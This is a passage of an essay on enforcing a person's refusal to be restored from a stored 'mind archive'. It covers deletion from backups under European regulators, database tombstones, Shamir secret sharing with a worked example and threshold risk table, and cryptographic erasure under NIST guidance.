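The board accepts that editing a backup is not always wise, because an organisation may need it intact after a ransomware attack. But the organisation should then record erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. *Spørgeskema i forbindelse med tilsynsbesøg*, a Danish questionnaire for inspection visits, asks how organisations do this and how they protect the log of deletions. If a company kept the log only on the system that failed, restoring a February backup would also restore the February log, which would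 not include a deletion made in March.

Poland's regulator, UODO, takes a stricter view. According to ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups*, it insists that organisations delete data from backups too, and choose backup systems that allow this. UODO's *Usuwanie danych z kopii zapasowych systemów informatycznych* considers an alternative, in which an organisation leaves the data in a backup until it is overwritten and uses it only to recover from an emergency.

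For mind archives, the Polish rule seems better when the order is to delete, because a company could restore somebody from one forgotten backup. When the order is to keep the archive inactive, the company need only reapply the order before anyone can use the reloaded system. It should fetch the orders from the registry, which the failure would not have affected. Keeping backups for less time would also help. Jisc's *GDPR* (2017) points out that an organisation needs each backup only for as long as it might take to discover that something has been destroyed. A company that discarded its general backups after a few months would have no ten-year-old, unlabelled copy of the woman to reload.

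Deleted data can also return without a backup if several computers hold copies and update one another. *Tombstones*, a manual page for the widely used database program Apache Cassandra, gives an example with three servers that hold the same record. One server goes offline, and someone deletes the record from the other two. When the third server comes back online, the repair process finds that the other two lack the record and copies it back to them, creating what the manual calls a zombie.

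Cassandra prevents this by writing a dated deletion marker, called a tombstone, instead of just removing the record. The returning server receives the marker, and its old record stays deleted. But markers take up space, so by default Cassandra may discard them after ten days. If a server is offline for longer than that, it can miss the deletion, and the record returns to all three servers.

Researchers at Xerox had already described the problem in *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (1989), which calls the markers death certificates. They considered discarding the markers everywhere after about 30 days, but preferred to keep dormant copies at a few randomly chosen sites. If an old record turned up later, a dormant marker would reactivate and spread through the network again. If five sites held dormant copies and half of the network's servers failed, the chance that all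 five had failed would be 1 in 32.

A reactivated marker needs two dates, one for the original deletion and one for the reactivation. If it had only the newer date, it would cancel a record that somebody had legitimately reinstated in between. The woman's order also needs two dates. If the registry sends her 2040 order out again in 2080, custodians must still treat it as older than a withdrawal she made in 2045.

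The registry should also keep her order permanently. A disk from a bankrupt company could sit in a warehouse for forty years before someone plugged it in, and no one could be sure beforehand that every copy had received the order. Databases discard markers to save space, but an order would be tiny compared with a mind archive, so discarding it would save little.

### A key in five pieces

Encryption would protect the archive from a company that ignored labels and rewrote its software, unless that company had the key. A single key holder could lose the key or misuse it. Giving copies to five people makes loss less likely but lets any one of them open the archive.

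Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, solved this problem with a method now called secret sharing. His example is a group of eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks and 252 keys each, while Shamir's method gives each scientist one number.

Here is how it works for five holders, any three of whom can recover the key:

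1. Write the key as a number, say 9. Choose a prime larger than both the key and the number of holders, say 17. From here on, keep only the remainder after dividing by 17.
2. Choose two more numbers at random, say 4 and 3, and form the expression 9 + 4*x* + 3*x*².
3. Give the first holder the value at *x* = 1, the second the value at *x* = 2, and so on. The five shares are 16, 12, 14, 5 and 2. Then destroy the expression and the original key.
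4. When the first three holders want the key, they calculate 3 × 16 − 3 × 12 + 14 = 26. Dividing by 17 leaves 9. Other groups of three use different multipliers but get the same answer.

Three shares are enough because only one expression of this form fits three points. Two shares give no information about the key. If the first two holders combine their shares, they can calculate 3 × 16 − 3 × 12 = 12, so they know that the key is 12 plus the third share. But the third share could be anything from 0 to 16, so all 17 possible keys remain equally likely. A real key might have 78 digits, with a similarly large prime. To require four shares instead of three, step 2 would use three random numbers.

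How many shares to require depends on which failure is worse. Suppose that, over some period, each of the five holders has a 10 percent chance of losing their share and a 10 percent chance of colluding to restore the woman. Suppose also that the holders' failures are independent. If the key takes three shares, it is lost when at least three holders lose theirs. The chance of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

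or about 0.86 percent. The chance that at least three collude is the same.

| Shares required | Chance that the key is lost | Chance that holders override the order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |

Cryptographers themselves have chosen badly when dividing a key. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) describes an election at the International Association for Cryptologic Research in which three trustees each held part of the key to the results, and all three parts were needed. One trustee lost his part, so nobody could ever read the votes. According to heise online's *WTF*, the association had apparently thought collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. It decided to rerun the election with a key that needed only two of the three trustees.

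With the 10 percent figures, that change would cut the chance of loss from 27 to 2.8 percent and raise the chance of collusion from 0.1 to 2.8 percent. This is a sensible trade for an election, which the association could rerun, and even more so for something irreplaceable that its owner wants back. But the woman does not want to return. If her order is genuine, losing the key means losing only the research she agreed to.

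The earlier discussion of doubtful orders used invented harm figures of 60 for restoring someone who refused and 100 for losing someone who wanted to return. With those figures, requiring four shares does less expected harm than requiring three if the order is more than about 94 percent likely to be genuine. An order that two interviewers had checked with her should meet that threshold, but one that a court was still examining might not.

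### Whether five holders are really five

All of these percentages depend on the holders failing independently, and they might not. One investment firm could buy three of the holders, a government could order all five to hand over their shares, or all five could store their shares with the same cloud company.

Suppose something of this kind has a 2 percent chance of making all five holders collude at once, and each holder's total risk is still 10 percent. The chance of an override rises from 0.86 percent to about 2.5 percent if three shares are required. If four are required, it rises from 0.05 percent to about 2 percent, more than forty times as much. Requiring another share does little against an event that affects every holder, so choosing holders with different owners, funders and governments would be more useful. No one has measured how often such holders would fail together.

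The 10 percent risk also needs a time period. If it applies to each decade and nobody replaces lost shares, each holder has a 65 percent chance of losing theirs within a century. The chance of losing a key that requires three shares is then about 77 percent. If the holders replace missing shares at the end of every decade, that chance falls to about 8 percent. The chance of an override over the century would also be about 8 percent, because each decade brings another opportunity to collude.

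Shamir shows that shares can be renewed without changing the key, by making a new polynomial with the same constant term and different random coefficients. Old and new shares don't work together, so a thief who copied one share in 2050 and two more in 2070 couldn't combine them to recover the key if the holders had renewed the shares in between. The simplest way to renew shares is to assemble the key on a computer, but whoever runs the computer could keep a copy. The holders should use one of the methods that renew shares without assembling the key.

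Shamir also describes giving important people more than one share, so that a company president could sign a cheque alone while junior executives would need colleagues to sign with them. A custodian might ask for two shares because it looks after the file. But it would then need only two accomplices to reach a threshold of four, so it would be safer for it to hold none.

### Erasing an archive by destroying its key

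Cryptographic erasure makes an encrypted archive useless by destroying every copy of its key, which is much quicker than destroying a large file. According to a July 2025 draft of NIST guidance, the operation typically takes a fraction of a second, though the encrypted data stay on the disk. It may be the only option for cloud storage, where customers cannot get at the physical disks.

The draft sets two conditions that matter for archives:

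- All the data must have been encrypted before anyone stored them. NIST warns against relying on the method if somebody turned on encryption after sensitive data were already on the device.
- Every copy of the key must go. A key in a backup, or one left with a third party for safekeeping, could bring the data back.

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the final guidance, published in September 2025. It adds advice on destroying keys and clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable (NIST, 2025). Both conditions appear to remain, according to *NIST 800-88 R2 Media Sanitization Guidelines*, an outline by BitRaser, a company that sells erasure software.

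Destroying the key does not make an unencrypted copy unreadable, because nobody needs a key to read it. Encrypting the original later does not change the copy. Fragments of the earlier, unencrypted file may also survive on the same disk, in space the user cannot reach. NIST gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical space, of which the user can reach only 900.

Dividing the key among several holders makes it easier to destroy, but its destruction is harder to verify. If four of five shares are needed to read the archive, any two holders can make it unreadable by destroying theirs, even without authorisation. But nobody can prove that a holder didn't keep a private copy of their share. In Shamir's account, a share counts as deleted only when the person leaving has made it inaccessible even to themselves.

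Destroying the key also leaves the encrypted file in existence. Encryption methods may weaken over a century, as signatures do, and someone who kept the file could wait until they were able to break the encryption. Destroying the key is therefore a good first step for a mind archive, but custodians should also destroy every encrypted copy they can find.

### Two companies and an unencrypted copy

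When the woman signs her order in 2040, both companies already have copies of her archive, and neither copy is encrypted.

At a minimum, the companies could attach labels telling their engineers what she refused and why the file is still there, but a buyer could remove the labels. If both companies also used software that checked the registry, an engineer could not run her by mistake. Neither measure would help if the second company went bankrupt and someone bought its old disks at auction.

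A divided key would protect those disks only if the second company had encrypted its copy and destroyed the readable version, including any in its backups. The first company cannot do this for it, so the law should require every custodian to encrypt its copies within a set time after an order takes effect and to report to the registry when it has finished. An inspector could look for readable copies on the company's systems but would not find one that an employee had taken home.

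Her five key holders might be the registry, the issuer, a court, a university ethics committee and a charity she chooses. If four of them were needed to decrypt her files, the two companies could not restore her from those files even if they bribed three.

Encryption is compatible with most of what her order allows. Engineers can copy an encrypted file to a new disk and compare its hash without the key. If the cipher starts to weaken, they can add a layer of stronger encryption. But converting the archive to a new format requires decrypting it, as does the research she agreed to. Each time the holders assemble the key, somebody has a chance to copy the key or the archive.

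Doing this rarely would be safer. The companies could leave the archive in its original format, since she has no use for a version that new machines can run. The university could take its measurements in one supervised session, on a computer with no network connection, and keep only the results. Shamir's example of company cheques has a similar safeguard. The signing device assembles the key for each signature and then destroys it.

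If the woman had asked for destruction, each company would have to destroy its key or its data separately, and the registry would still have to keep her order in case an old disk appeared.

### Why keep an archive that nobody may run?

If a refusal is permanent, there seems to be little point in keeping the archive. According to the data protection board's report, European law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than their purpose requires, but allows them to refuse erasure for certain reasons, including scientific research and archiving in the public interest. Those rules mostly protect living people, but it is also useful to ask what anybody still needs the dead woman's archive for.

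Research is one answer, because she agreed to it and might have been proud of it. But once the university has the measurements it needs, it may have no further use for a complete copy of her mind.

The best reason to keep an archive is that the order might be forged or belong to someone else, and deletion would then destroy a person who wanted to come back. Some people may also want to refuse restoration without being erased, and they need no further reason for that preference. Someone who refuses CPR might likewise want their body treated in a certain way.

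The best reason to delete is that a single failure in any year is enough to break a refusal. If there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that someone gets past every safeguard, the chance is about 10 percent over a century and about 39 percent over 500 years. The people who keep the archive in 2500 may not respect a law from 2040. Deletion is the only method that doesn't depend on their good behaviour, and it also protects her memories if someone learns to read them without running her.

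Mistakes are most likely to be discovered in the early years, when witnesses are alive and records are fresh, while the risk of an override adds up for as long as the archive exists. This is a reason to keep the archive for a while and then delete it. One organisation in the data protection board's report does something similar on a small scale. When its retention period ends, it moves a person's data to a separate system that employees cannot access, then permanently erases the data a month later.

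A month would be too short a delay before destroying a mind. The woman's form could give her the option of having her archive kept encrypted for, say, twenty years after her death and then destroyed, unless a court was still considering a claim that the order was false. Evidence that appeared after the archive was destroyed could not help her, but nobody would have to guard it for centuries.

The form should ask about deletion separately, and leaving that question blank should not permit it. The decision has to be hers, because otherwise a company could use deletion to stop paying for storage. The issuer should also tell her plainly that both companies can destroy every copy they know about, but that neither can promise there are no others.
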